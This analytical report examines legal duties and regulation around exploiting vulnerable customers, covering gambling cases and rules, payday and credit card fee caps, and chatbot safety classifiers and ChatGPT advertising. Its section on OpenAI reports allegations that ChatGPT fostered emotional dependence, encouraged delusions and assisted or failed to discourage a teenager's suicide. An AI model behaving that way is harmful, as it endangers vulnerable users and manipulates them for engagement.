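In the first case, a former customer named Gibson said Betfair knew or ought to have known that he was a problem gambler. Psychiatrists for both sides agreed that he had a gambling disorder, but the trial court found that Betfair did not know this and had no reason to know it, according to MediaWrites, a blog by the law firm Bird & Bird. The Court of Appeal dismissed Gibson's appeal on 8 December 2025, according to 3VB's *Court of Appeal Judgment in “Landmark” Gambling Dispute*.

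Gibson also relied on the regulator's code, which required operators to have procedures for dealing with customers whose behaviour concerned them. The judges saw no practical difference between having such concerns and the test of whether Betfair knew or ought to have known, so the finding that it did not know counted against him under the code as well. He also argued that his bets were void because Betfair had broken its licence conditions. This could have entitled him to his money back, but the argument failed.

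The second claim came from the family of Luke Ashton, who died by suicide in April 2021. They alleged that Betfair had encouraged him to bet, which worsened his gambling disorder and contributed to his death, according to Claims Journal's *UK's Betfair Fighting Landmark Lawsuit on Duty of Care to Gamblers* (2026). Betfair denied this. The family's complaint was that Betfair had failed to intervene and, more seriously, that it had urged a vulnerable man to keep betting.

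Mr Justice Swift dismissed the claim in November 2026. He held that an operator has a duty to prevent psychiatric injury only if the injury is foreseeable. According to *High Court gives important judgment on gambling operators’ duty of care* (Andrews, 2026), that is likely only if the operator has notice of a diagnosed gambling disorder or the customer's behaviour is so extreme that it shows a total lack of control. The evidence did not establish that Ashton had a gambling disorder, and the injury was not foreseeable. Swift did not have to decide whether Betfair's conduct had contributed to the death, so the family's allegation remains unresolved.

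He also refused to turn the regulator's rules into a duty that customers could enforce. He reasoned that the regulator is concerned with a much wider range of harm and that its rules are too imprecise for deciding individual claims. Parliament had itself distinguished between breaking the regulator's code and being liable to a customer. He stressed the difficulty of identifying people at risk and the importance the law gives to personal autonomy. Andrews writes for the barristers' chambers that represented Betfair's operator, but a lawyer at another firm reads the decision similarly. In *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026), Bethan Lloyd of Wiggin, which acts for Sky Betting, says the decision matters mainly because it narrows the circumstances in which an operator can be held to have known about a disorder.

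A risk score fits this test badly. Suppose an accurate model gives each of 1,000 customers of a betting company an 80% probability of gambling disorder. The company can be almost certain that several hundred of them have the disorder. Yet it has no notice of a diagnosis for any of them, and many may never have behaved in a way that shows a total loss of control. The company could therefore keep sending offers to all 1,000 and might still owe none of them a duty in negligence. A future court could treat a very high score as notice, especially if the company's own staff did, but Swift's test offers little support for that.

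The test also gives companies a reason not to ask customers about their health, because a company that asks is more likely to learn of a diagnosis and so acquire a duty. Regulators can counter this by requiring companies to look for signs of harm, but a customer can't sue for damages merely because a company has ignored the requirement.

### American claims against sportsbooks

A federal court in New Jersey reached a similar result. Sam Antar alleged that the online casino operator BetMGM knew he was a compulsive gambler and kept him betting with bonuses and attention from VIP staff. BetMGM argued that it owed him no legal duty, and in 2024 the judge dismissed his suit. She noted that New Jersey regulates casinos in detail but had not forbidden them to entice compulsive gamblers. At that stage of an American case, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and asks whether it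 would justify a remedy, so the dismissal meant that BetMGM would not have been liable even if Antar had proved his allegations. The court did not decide whether they were true.

Consumer protection law may offer a way around the missing duty. In April 2025 the city of Baltimore sued DraftKings and FanDuel, the two largest American sportsbooks, under its own consumer protection ordinance. The city directly alleged revenue use, claiming that the companies used customers' data to identify people with signs of gambling problems and targeted them with promotions. To prove this, it would need something like a comparison of customers' daily risk scores with the offers they received, which outsiders have so far been unable to make.

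### Claims that OpenAI detected distress and did not act

The best-known claim against a chatbot company concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone who could help. By contrast, they say, ChatGPT would refuse requests for copyrighted text.

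If those figures are right, the system predicted the risk correctly, but the rule for acting on that prediction failed. A threshold of 90% would have avoided most false alarms, and Adam's messages would still have crossed it 23 times. But each score rates a single message rather than the person who wrote it, and OpenAI could reasonably have worried that ending the conversation would leave a distressed teenager with nobody to talk to. That is a stronger argument against ending the conversation than against involving a human.

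In its November 2025 court answer, OpenAI denied that it had caused his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk long before he used it, and that he had broken the terms of use, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. OpenAI's position was therefore that it did act on the signal, and the dispute is partly about whether repeatedly suggesting help was enough. Both accounts come from the parties' court papers, and neither is a court finding.

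The parents also accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to encourage emotional dependence. This is closer to alleging that the company profited from vulnerability, but it still differs from what RTM alleged against Sky Betting. A chatbot designed to keep every user talking would also keep a suicidal user talking, even if nobody used his distress to choose what to sell him. To show that OpenAI profited from the signs of his distress, the family would need evidence that the company, or a system it had trained, treated him differently because he was distressed and gained from doing so.

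State governments have since brought claims that depend less on what OpenAI knew about any one user. Eight attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Their complaints say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

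These are still allegations, mostly of failures to protect people and of misleading statements about safety. But a claim that a company misled the public depends largely on what it told its customers and whether that was true. The states may therefore avoid the problem that defeated Gibson, who had to show what Betfair knew, or should have known, about him.

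## What happened when rules changed

The English courts have left much of the protection of gamblers to the Gambling Commission, which licenses betting companies in Britain. When the Commission changes how a company may treat customers, the company's records and models stay much the same, so if the company then treats the same customer differently, the new rule is the most likely reason. Lenders have also faced new rules, and researchers could compare American credit card accounts affected by a new law with similar accounts that it didn't cover.

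### How VIP schemes rewarded the heaviest spenders

A betting company can find its highest-spending customers without a sophisticated model. For years many companies enrolled them in VIP schemes, which gave them a dedicated member of staff, personalised bonuses, gifts and hospitality. At nine of the largest operators, VIPs made up between 2% and 5% of customers but accounted for between 48% and 83% of deposits, according to Commission figures reported in Racing Post's *Being a VIP should be decided by customers*. Even if VIPs were 5% of an operator's customers and accounted for only 48% of its deposits, the average VIP would have deposited about 17 times as much as the average non-VIP.

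Heavy spending makes a gambler valuable to a gambling company, but it is also a sign of risk. In *Changes to the licence conditions and codes of practice* (2020), the Gambling Commission acknowledged that the value of these customers could bring a company's legal duties into conflict with its short-term commercial aims. Companies had often assumed, without checking, that big spenders were rich. Some had left VIPs out of their normal procedures for contacting customers who might be in trouble.

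Former VIPs told the Commission that companies used offers to get them to spend faster, bring them back after a break or placate them after heavy losses. The Commission's own cases suggested that offers led to extra spending when customers had just lost heavily or emptied their accounts, and were therefore more willing to take risks. Racing Post's *Bookmakers could face ban on VIP status for big-spending customers* reported that seven in ten of the Commission's enforcement cases against online operators involved VIPs or other very large spenders.

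### The restrictions of 2020

Gambling companies used to give gifts to customers who spent heavily. Under guidance that took effect on 30 October 2020, a company should have up-to-date evidence of a customer's identity, occupation and source of money before offering VIP incentives. It should review each VIP's account at least every quarter and keep a record of its decisions. If the customer has ever used a scheme covering several operators to bar himself from gambling, a senior manager has to approve the offer, and the company has to impose a deposit or spending limit.

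A panel of people who had experienced gambling harm wanted the Gambling Commission to ban VIP schemes. Some respondents argued instead that customers who failed the checks should remain VIPs so that staff could watch them more closely. The Commission strongly disagreed, because that would make extra support depend on joining a programme designed to increase spending.

The Gambling Commission later estimated that the number of customers in VIP schemes had fallen by 90%. Much of that fall seems to have come before the new guidance. Membership had already dropped by up to 70%, according to Lewis Silkin's *Hey big spender VIP schemes in the spotlight*.

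The industry's trade body, the Betting and Gaming Council, attributed the early fall to its own code of conduct. But the Gambling Commission had been considering a ban and had told operators to improve or face tougher action. It again warned that it would ban the schemes unless companies improved when it announced the guidance in *New rules to stamp out irresponsible 'VIP customer' practices* (2020). The code is therefore weak evidence that companies would have given up their VIPs without pressure.

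Membership is also an imperfect measure of what companies did, because a company could remove a gambler from its VIP list and keep sending him bonuses. The Commission foresaw this and applied the guidance to any tailored incentive linked to heavy or frequent gambling, whatever the company calls the customer. But the 90% figure counts only members, so it doesn't measure how much former VIPs went on to lose.

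One company did publish a revenue figure. When the Commission fined the online operators 32Red and Platinum Gaming £7.1 million in March 2023, the business said its British revenue from high-risk players had fallen by 57% between early 2020 and late 2022, according to Sanderson (2023), in *32Red and Platinum Gaming fined 7.1m by the Gambling Commission*. If that is accurate, it is a large sacrifice. But the company decided who counted as high-risk, and the figure would also have fallen if its monitoring system had missed more of these players. In October 2025 the Commission fined Platinum Gaming again, this time £10 million. The Gambling Commission's *£10m fine for online operator Platinum Gaming Limited* (2025) lists among the failings a system that had not identified a player at risk of harm.

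### The ban on marketing to customers at risk

On 12 February 2023 the Gambling Commission went further and required all online operators to stop sending direct or targeted marketing to customers who show strong indicators of harm, and to prevent them from taking up new bonuses. Under its *Customer interaction guidance* (2023), operators should act as soon as practicable, using automation in some cases, and should extend the restrictions to all their products and, where relevant, to other companies in their group.

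Free bets, free spins on specific games and matched deposits count as bonuses, but a random prize open to every customer generally does not. If a customer is partway through earning a bonus when the company detects the problem, the company must decide whether to let him finish, and "commercial considerations should play no part" in a decision to withdraw the offer. The ban does not cover gifts other than money, but companies should still withhold any that would increase the risk of harm.

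The consent cases lacked this rule. If a company has detected strong signs of harm in a gambler, his click on a consent box no longer permits the company to market to him. However, he cannot sue merely because the company ignores the ban.

However, the rule lets each company set its own threshold, because it applies to strong indicators of harm "as defined within the licensee's processes". A company that flags fewer people has fewer to take off its mailing list. The hypothetical betting company with 3,000 harmed customers could choose its high threshold and keep marketing to 2,100 of them without breaking this rule. It might still break the Commission's separate requirement to have effective systems for detecting harm.

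### Enforcement up to 2026

The Gambling Commission's *Petfre (Gibraltar) Limited Public Statement* (2026) found that from October 2023 to December 2025 the online business of Betfred, a British bookmaker, had no clear definition of a strong indicator of harm and no automatic process for dealing with customers who showed one. After its system flagged an account for review, it would not flag that account again for seven days. Staff contacted one customer who had passed a deposit trigger and decided to take no further action. Nobody intervened as he deposited and lost another £17,900 over the next 24 hours.

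The Commission found breaches of several rules in this case but not of the marketing ban. Yet the ban relies on the same definition, so it is hard to see how the company could have applied it reliably. Betfred's operator paid £900,000, about 50 times what this man lost in a day. The Commission gave it credit for quickly drawing up a plan to fix the problems, but some lasted about 18 months after the inspection that prompted the case.

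In another case the Gambling Commission did find that an operator had breached the marketing ban, along with other requirements, during periods between September 2022 and July 2024. In 2022 the Commission also fined Sky Betting and Gaming £1.17 million over marketing to people who had excluded themselves from gambling. These customers "should absolutely not be sent direct marketing", the regulator's chief executive said, according to iGB Affiliate's *Sky Betting and Gaming fined £1.17m over self-exclusion breaches*. Self-exclusion is about as clear a signal as a company can receive, so poor prediction cannot explain that failure.

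Several operators have paid more than once, as the enforcement record in Gambling Commission (2026) makes clear.

| Operator | Earlier penalty | Later penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Petfre (Betfred online) | £2.9m, September 2022 | £240,000, October 2025; £900,000, June 2026 |
| Spreadex | £1.36m, August 2022 | £2m, May 2025 |
| AG Communications | £237,600, November 2022 | £1.4m, March 2025 |
| Platinum Gaming | £7.1m, March 2023 (with 32Red) | £10m, October 2025 |
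| Videoslots | £2m, June 2023 | £650,000, November 2025 |
| Done Brothers | £3.25m, July 2023 | £825,000, December 2025 |

The penalties cover various failings, including poor controls against money laundering. But a repeat penalty could mean either that the first cost the company less than compliance would have, or that its systems were complicated and badly run. Details of some cases favour the second explanation. CMS's *Gambling operators hit by flurry of Gambling Commission regulatory action* describes a Spreadex customer who repeatedly hit a daily deposit limit in a short period without prompting any stronger response. At QuinnBet, which paid £609,104 in August 2026, the Gambling Commission found no broad systemic failure, but the operator's deposit limits had stopped working for a time while it moved to a new platform.

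The number of penalties is a poor measure of how many companies comply. The Commission published a series of cases between May and December 2025 and then paused until the following summer, according to CMS's *Gambling Commission targets software suppliers and operators in latest enforcement round*. The six-month gap probably reflects how long investigations take rather than a temporary improvement in compliance. For example, the Betfred statement came two years after the inspection.

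### The British cap on payday loans

Parliament ordered the FCA to cap the price of payday loans in December 2013. Some lenders were then charging up to 4% a day, and a typical customer took out six loans a year, according to the FCA's *High-cost short-term credit*. Since 2 January 2015, lenders may charge no more than 0.8% of the loan per day in interest and fees and no more than £15 for late payment, and borrowers never have to repay more than twice what they borrowed.

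The cap cut the cost of a typical loan from more than £100 to about £60. The FCA (2017) calculated that this saved 760,000 borrowers a total of £150 million a year, which is nearly £200 each, or the saving on about five loans. A report by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, found that the average cost fell from 1.3% a day in 2013 to 0.7% in 2015. The lenders' trade body paid for this report, so it is reassuring that its findings agree with the FCA's.

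Lenders' revenue from late charges roughly halved, so they do not seem to have recovered the money that way. These figures do not show whether they earned more by lending larger sums or for longer.

Default rates in 2016 were about a third of those in 2014. The FCA took this as a sign that lenders had become less likely to lend to people who could not afford to repay. But a price cap can reduce defaults even if lenders care no more about affordability than before. For a lender with no other costs, cutting the fee on a £200 loan from £100 to £60 lowers the chance of default at which the loan breaks even from 33% to 23%. An applicant with a 30% chance of default is then no longer worth accepting, even though neither the applicant nor the lender's model has changed.

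The cap therefore makes some unaffordable loans unprofitable, but only those to people who are likely to default on the payday loan itself. Loans to people who repay by missing the rent remain profitable.

None of these studies had a comparison group. The FCA compared borrowers before and after the change, and the debt charity StepChange compared its clients from the first half of 2013 with those from the first half of 2016. StepChange's *The impact of the FCA rules on the payday loan industry* lists limits on rolling over loans, stronger guidance on affordability and new health warnings alongside the cap. Any of these could have reduced defaults, and so could an improving economy.

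### The American limits on credit card fees

The evidence from the United States is much stronger. The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009 restricted fees on consumer credit cards but not on small-business cards. Banks issue both kinds through the same departments, check applicants with the same personal credit scores and hold the cardholder personally liable. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues used business cards to estimate what would have happened to consumer cards without the Act. Their data covered 160 million accounts at the eight largest banks.

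Their method, called difference-in-differences, measures the effect as

(C₂ − C₁) − (B₂ − B₁),

where C is the average fee on consumer cards, B the average fee on business cards, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after the Act. If the financial crisis pushed both kinds of fee down equally, the subtraction removes its influence. Fees and interest on the two kinds of card had moved in parallel before the Act, which makes the comparison credible.

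From February 2010, banks could charge a fee for exceeding the credit limit only if the customer had opted in. From August 2010, they generally could not charge more than $25 for a late payment, or $35 if one of the previous six payments had also been late.

| | Credit score below 660 | Credit score of 660 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all borrowing | 23% | 77% |
| Fall in yearly fees, as a share of the average balance | 5.3 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
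| Fall in yearly fees per account | $57.69 | $7.59 |

Applied to all American credit card debt, the savings come to $11.9 billion a year. They went mainly to people with low credit scores, who had been the banks' most profitable borrowers. Before the Act, cardholders with scores below 620 paid more in fees than in interest. Even after very high losses from default in this group, the banks earned a yearly profit of 7.9% on its balances, compared with an average of 1.6%.

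Critics had predicted that banks would offset a limit on fees by raising interest rates. Agarwal and colleagues show that this would happen if competition were perfect, because banks would already be using their fee income to lower rates. It would also happen if customers noticed every fee, because they would then care only about the total price. A limit on fees can make borrowing cheaper overall only if competition is imperfect and customers overlook some of the charges.

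Agarwal and colleagues found no increase in interest. Their best estimate is that the banks recovered about none of the lost fees this way, though the data are consistent with a recovery of up to 61%. Even then, borrowers with low scores would have kept savings of about 2 percentage points. The researchers also found no increase in other income from the cards. The banks' own figures fit these results. J.P. Morgan's chief executive expected the Act to cost his bank up to $750 million a year in profit, and Bank of America put its own cost at $800 million.

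When the late fee limits took effect, every customer started with a clean record, and most late fees fell to $25. As customers missed further payments, banks charged them the $35 fee that the law allowed for repeated late payment, and by November 2010 it was more common than the $25 fee. Banks still charged people more for a history of late payment, which they could have treated as a sign that someone needed help.

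The same Act also included a gentler remedy, which required monthly statements to show how much a customer would need to pay each month to clear the debt in three years. The share of accounts paying about that amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. This saved customers at most $57 million a year in interest. A more visible message might have saved more, since many people who bank online never open the statement, but the limits on fees saved about 200 times as much as this one did.

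### Illegal sites and people left without credit

Opponents of such rules argue that the people the rules are meant to protect will go somewhere worse. A gambler who has to show his payslips may move to an unlicensed site that requires no documents, and a borrower whom every lender refuses may turn to a loan shark or fail to pay for heating. The objection is serious because illegal operators have no duty of care.

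The harm from displacement depends on how many people move and how much worse off they become. Suppose a rule saves each customer who stays g pounds a year, and each customer who moves loses h pounds a year more than before. The rule does more good than harm if the share who move is below g/(g + h). If staying saves £1,000 and moving costs £3,000, the rule does more harm than good once more than a quarter of customers move. The people most likely to move may also be the most addicted, which would raise h.

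In gambling, there is little evidence for or against large-scale displacement to unregulated operators. Some respondents to the consultation on VIP schemes warned the Gambling Commission that customers would switch to unregulated sites or open several accounts to avoid the checks. Nearly half of the 81 responses came from licence holders, who stood to lose revenue, and the warnings were predictions made before the rule took effect. Raids on illegal gambling dens and the sentencing of a bookmaker who took bets on WhatsApp show that an illegal market exists, but not whether the rules enlarged it.

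The Norwegian phone call trial is somewhat reassuring because the calls did not drive customers away, but Norsk Tipping had few legal competitors. In *Evidence theme 4*, a 2023 research plan, Britain's regulator, the Gambling Commission, doubted whether results from countries with few licensed operators would hold in Britain.

Some rules are probably more likely than others to drive gamblers to other sites. A marketing ban only stops the offers a gambler receives. He can still bet with the same company without providing documents, so he has little reason to leave unless another site offers him a bonus. A demand for proof of income gives him a stronger reason. The risk that gamblers will leave is therefore a better argument against intrusive checks than against marketing bans.

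For credit cards, the fear that the rules would reduce credit looks mostly unfounded. Agarwal and colleagues found no change in cardholders' credit limits or borrowing, and both estimates were precise. They also found no change in the number of new accounts, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful fall, so some new applicants with poor scores may have found it harder to get a card.

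Payday borrowers are more likely to have lost access, because a cap works partly by lowering the default risk lenders will accept, which leads them to refuse more people. It is much less clear that this harmed them. The comparison of accepted and refused applicants in the earlier British data is only weak evidence of harm, because lenders had chosen whom to accept. StepChange surveyed people who already had payday debts, so its survey is a poor guide to people every lender refused.

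### Separating the rule from everything else

The CARD Act study comes closest to isolating the effect of a change in the rules, because the same banks used the same credit scores for both kinds of card in the same years. The researchers also checked whether banks acted early, and found no rise in interest on consumer cards in the nine months between May 2009, when President Obama signed the Act, and the date most of it took effect. With VIP schemes, by contrast, most of the fall came before the guidance took effect, so a comparison starting that day would miss it.

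Even the American study has weaknesses. The Act also restricted interest rate increases on existing balances, which may partly explain why banks did not recover the lost fees. Agarwal and colleagues found no increase on new accounts either, where banks had more freedom to raise rates. But if a bank recovered some of its losses by raising interest on consumer and business cards alike, the comparison would not detect it. The data also end less than two years after the main provisions took effect, too soon to see whether banks left the market or redesigned their products.

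British gambling rules have changed so often that the effects of each change are nearly impossible to separate. Around the time of the VIP restrictions, the Gambling Commission also banned gambling with credit cards, tightened identity checks and stopped operators from letting customers reverse a withdrawal. The pandemic also disrupted sport and closed betting shops in 2020. Further rules came into force on 19 January 2026 (Duncalf, 2026, *Reminder*). They ban promotions that combine different kinds of gambling and limit how many times a customer has to stake a bonus before withdrawing it.

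The prediction sometimes changed too. According to the Gambling Commission, most of the requirements that accompany the marketing ban took effect in September 2022. Under them, companies had to improve how they identify customers at risk. If a company now sends fewer bonuses to people in trouble, it may be obeying the ban, or it may have found people it previously overlooked. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by applying the same risk model to customers' records from before and after the ban began in February 2023, then comparing the offers that people with the same score received.

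That would require data from the operators. In its 2023 research plan, the Gambling Commission said it would seek more access to account records, and it still listed the effectiveness of operators' harm-detection algorithms as an open question. In July 2026, it decided to introduce financial risk assessments for high-spending online gamblers in stages (Dawson, 2026, *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments*). This may give researchers a better opportunity. If the stages reach some customers before others, researchers can compare the two groups to see whether customers who face an assessment gamble less or take their money to unlicensed sites.

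## Safety classifiers in chat assistants and what could bind their use

British betting companies decide what counts as a strong sign of harm, but the Gambling Commission tells them to stop marketing to a customer once they see one. Companies that run chat assistants mostly decide both what counts as a sign of harm and what to do about it. They use *safety classifiers*, models that label conversations or accounts so that the product responds differently. A classifier may label a conversation as showing suicidal intent, for example, or an account as belonging to a child. OpenAI also uses such labels to decide who sees advertising in ChatGPT.

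### What ChatGPT detects

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or about 1.2 million of about 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. When ChatGPT detects distress, it can suggest a helpline, or OpenAI can pass the conversation to a model that handles such cases more carefully. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive an alert if OpenAI detects a serious safety concern, according to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*.

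Because suicidal intent is rare, even a good classifier will be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are in danger, and a classifier flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people in danger and 9,985 others, so only about 12% of the flagged people would be in danger. That is accurate enough to justify showing a helpline number, which does little harm to people flagged by mistake, but not sending the police. Yet people in danger would still be about 80 times as common in the flagged group as among users in general, so the label could be very useful to someone who wants to sell things to desperate people.

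OpenAI began rolling out a second system, age prediction, on 20 January 2026, as Panzer (2026) reported in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*. The model uses how long an account has existed, when the user is active, changes in usage over time and the user's stated age, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*. It may also use the general topics a person discusses.

If the model predicts that a user is under 18, OpenAI moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, which shows no ads and reduces content such as violent roleplay and advice on unhealthy dieting. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that adults can reverse a mistake by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, which deletes it within seven days. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age.

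In *Building towards age prediction*, OpenAI promised to treat users as under 18 whenever it was not confident about their age. This low threshold became more expensive once ChatGPT carried ads, because an adult whom the model mistakes for a teenager brings in no advertising revenue. OpenAI's guide for users gives neither the threshold nor the error rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether ads changed either one.

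### Where ads may appear

OpenAI started testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, among adults on its Free plan and cheap Go plan. By August it had extended them to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The company needs the money. In the third quarter of 2026 it reportedly took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026).

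The ads are labeled and appear below ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* states that a separate system chooses the ads, that advertisers cannot influence the answers, and that advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks.

OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated on 20 November 2026, bars ads from two kinds of conversation. "Brand unsafe" conversations include those involving hate, weapons, gambling and suicidal crises. "Sensitive user contexts" include unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, a sensitive health condition, grief, loneliness, unstable housing and serious financial hardship.

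Advertisers also want some of these exclusions. AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* quotes the head of an advertising technology firm as saying that nobody wants to appear next to a "really terrible prompt". OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason to keep a food company's ad away from a suicidal user. That reason is much weaker when a user is in debt, because a lender may want to advertise beside that conversation.

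OpenAI's classifiers assess whether a sensitive subject is central to the conversation, and a passing reference does not necessarily rule out an ad. The airline passenger in the earlier experiment, who mentioned that money was extremely tight while asking about a refund, might therefore still see one. This is defensible because people often complain about money without being in trouble. But it also lets OpenAI show more or fewer ads to people in difficulty by changing how it interprets "serious" and "central", without rewriting its public policy.

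### Whether a sensitive chat can influence a later ad

Suppose an American user tells ChatGPT on Monday that she cannot pay her rent. Under OpenAI's rules, she should see no ad in that conversation. On Thursday, she asks in a new conversation how personal loans work. A loan ad may appear below the answer, and Monday's conversation may have influenced which ad she sees.

When ad personalisation is on, OpenAI may use memories and recent chats to choose an ad. OpenAI says that ads cannot appear near sensitive topics and that advertisers never receive sensitive information. Neither rule stops OpenAI from using a sensitive conversation to choose an ad shown in a later one, and its ad policies do not prohibit this either. Under its European privacy policy, OpenAI uses past chats to personalise ads if the user consents, and there is no exception for sensitive chats. OpenAI says it uses only "select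 signals" from past activity, so it may leave out sensitive chats in practice, but it does not commit to this in any of these documents.

The closest thing to a commitment is a sentence in OpenAI's US privacy policy. In the March version, preserved in ConductAtlas' *No Sensitive Data Inference Processing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not process sensitive personal data to infer a consumer's characteristics. WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* points out that the policy does not define "sensitive". The sentence briefly disappeared in May 2026. OpenAI called this a mistake and restored a similar sentence.

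This wording resembles California's privacy law, which counts health information as sensitive but not the fact that someone is behind with the rent. If OpenAI uses the same definition, its promise would not protect the woman in the example. The promise is also hard to take literally, because a classifier that removes ads from a conversation about a user's illness has to infer from sensitive data that the user is ill.

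ChatGPT's memory feature could make past conversations very useful for advertising. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 memory entries. According to a Futurism passage quoted in Werdmuller's *ChatGPT knows everything about its users* (2026), ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. An entry recording that someone worries about debt is a sign of vulnerability, even if no safety classifier produced it.

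ChatGPT users can turn off ad personalisation, or keep it on without letting it use past chats and memory. It is on by default in the United States, according to Wigington Intelligence's *OpenAI's February 2026 Privacy Policy*. In its European policy, OpenAI relies on consent for personalised ads, and *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a choice that users see before personalisation begins. OpenAI still uses the current conversation to pick an ad when personalisation is off.

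### Health and finance advertisers

When OpenAI introduced ads in February, it said they could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April it ended its blanket block on ads in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. Search Engine Journal noticed that the February announcement no longer matched the rules. OpenAI's help page now refers to "personal health" instead of "health", so a user may see an ad after asking how blood pressure monitors work but should not see one after describing her own heart disease.

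In July OpenAI set out which health and finance advertisers it might accept. It approves them case by case and mostly limits them to the United States. The current list includes health insurance, dietary supplements, minor cosmetic procedures, credit cards, mortgages and personal loans. OpenAI refuses all gambling ads and ads for health products that "prey on body image, distress, or vulnerable conditions".

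It also refuses ads for credit repair, debt settlement and debt assistance. This is reasonable, since people in debt attract firms that charge high fees for little help. But the ban means that a user with money problems cannot see an ad for help with her existing debts, though she may see one for another loan.

### How a label could select an ad or an offer

The way OpenAI charges for ads affects how much a vulnerability signal is worth to it. Early advertisers paid $60 per thousand views, or 6 cents a view, whoever the viewer was. In April 2026 OpenAI also began to sell ads by the click, according to Battelle (2026) in *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale*. If an advertiser pays b dollars per click and c is the probability that a given user will click, the expected revenue from showing the ad is

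b × c.

Suppose a lender pays $4 per click, and 1% of ordinary users click but 5% of users who are short of money do. The ad earns an average of 4 cents each time an ordinary user sees it and 20 cents each time a user short of money does. A system that maximised revenue would learn to show the ad to people short of money, even if it had no label for financial hardship.

OpenAI said in February that it would put the most relevant ad first, and it now says it considers relevance, advertisers' bids and other factors when ranking ads. But clicks are a common measure of relevance, so even a system designed only to show relevant ads might learn to show loan ads to people in financial trouble.

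A company could also use the labels themselves. In the table, the last column is hypothetical.

| Label | OpenAI's stated use | Possible revenue use |
|---|---|---|
| Probably under 18 | No ads, less sensitive content | Promote features that keep teenagers talking |
| Serious financial hardship | No ad in that conversation | Advertise a loan in a later one |
| Sensitive health condition | No ad in that conversation | Advertise supplements in a later one |
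| Emotional dependence on ChatGPT | No ad in that conversation | Offer a subscription when the user nears the message limit |

OpenAI already uses its age label both to withhold ads and to allow them. It removes all ads from accounts it thinks belong to minors, and allows ads with mature content only for eligible logged-in users. Since its policies ban ads for alcohol, gambling and sexual products, mature content probably means content such as violent films and games. OpenAI has also said that age prediction lets it "treat adults like adults". In January 2026 it was preparing an "adult mode" for verified users, according to a Reuters report cited in Gulf News' *ChatGPT will now guess your age to protect teens from sensitive content*. It later dropped its plans for an erotic version, but it could still use the label to control access to other adult features.

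Companies could also use predictions of vulnerability to sell subscriptions, though this use is less obvious. OpenAI shares some user data with other companies to advertise its paid plans to people on the Free plan. WIRED found the setting that allows this sharing on by default in two free accounts and off in two paid ones. OpenAI says it shares identifiers such as cookie IDs, not conversations, so there is no sign that it uses emotional dependence to choose whom to target. But even without such targeting, people who depend on ChatGPT have the strongest reason to pay. Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages. That limit matters much more to somebody who talks to ChatGPT for hours every night than to somebody who occasionally asks for a recipe.

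The signal can also come from the advertiser. Cox (2026), in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, bought two test ads and found that advertisers could upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT users. An advertiser needs at least 25,000 matched users to target the people on a list or bid more for them. This minimum prevents an advertiser from singling out one person, but a large lender could easily find 25,000 customers who had missed a payment. OpenAI's ad policies do not restrict how an advertiser compiles its list, although OpenAI's other terms may.

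### Meta, Anthropic and Replika

On 16 December 2025, Meta started using people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise content and ads, though not at first in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Someone who chats about hiking may later see ads for boots on Instagram. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show ads.

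Meta's promise limits ad selection more clearly than OpenAI's because it covers what Meta may learn from a conversation, not only where an ad may appear. But its list of topics closely follows the special categories in European data law and omits debt, loneliness and bereavement. A user who told Meta AI about her rent would therefore have no more protection under this promise than she has with ChatGPT.

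Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, announced in February 2026 that Claude would carry no ads or sponsored links and that advertisers would not influence its answers. It argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would give a company a reason to keep people talking. Anthropic also runs a classifier for suicide and self-harm, which prompts Claude's app to show a banner with sources of help. The no-ads policy rules out using the classifier's output to select an ad. Anthropic still has a commercial motive, because it sells subscriptions. The commitment is also only company policy, though Anthropic said it would explain why if it ever had to revisit it.

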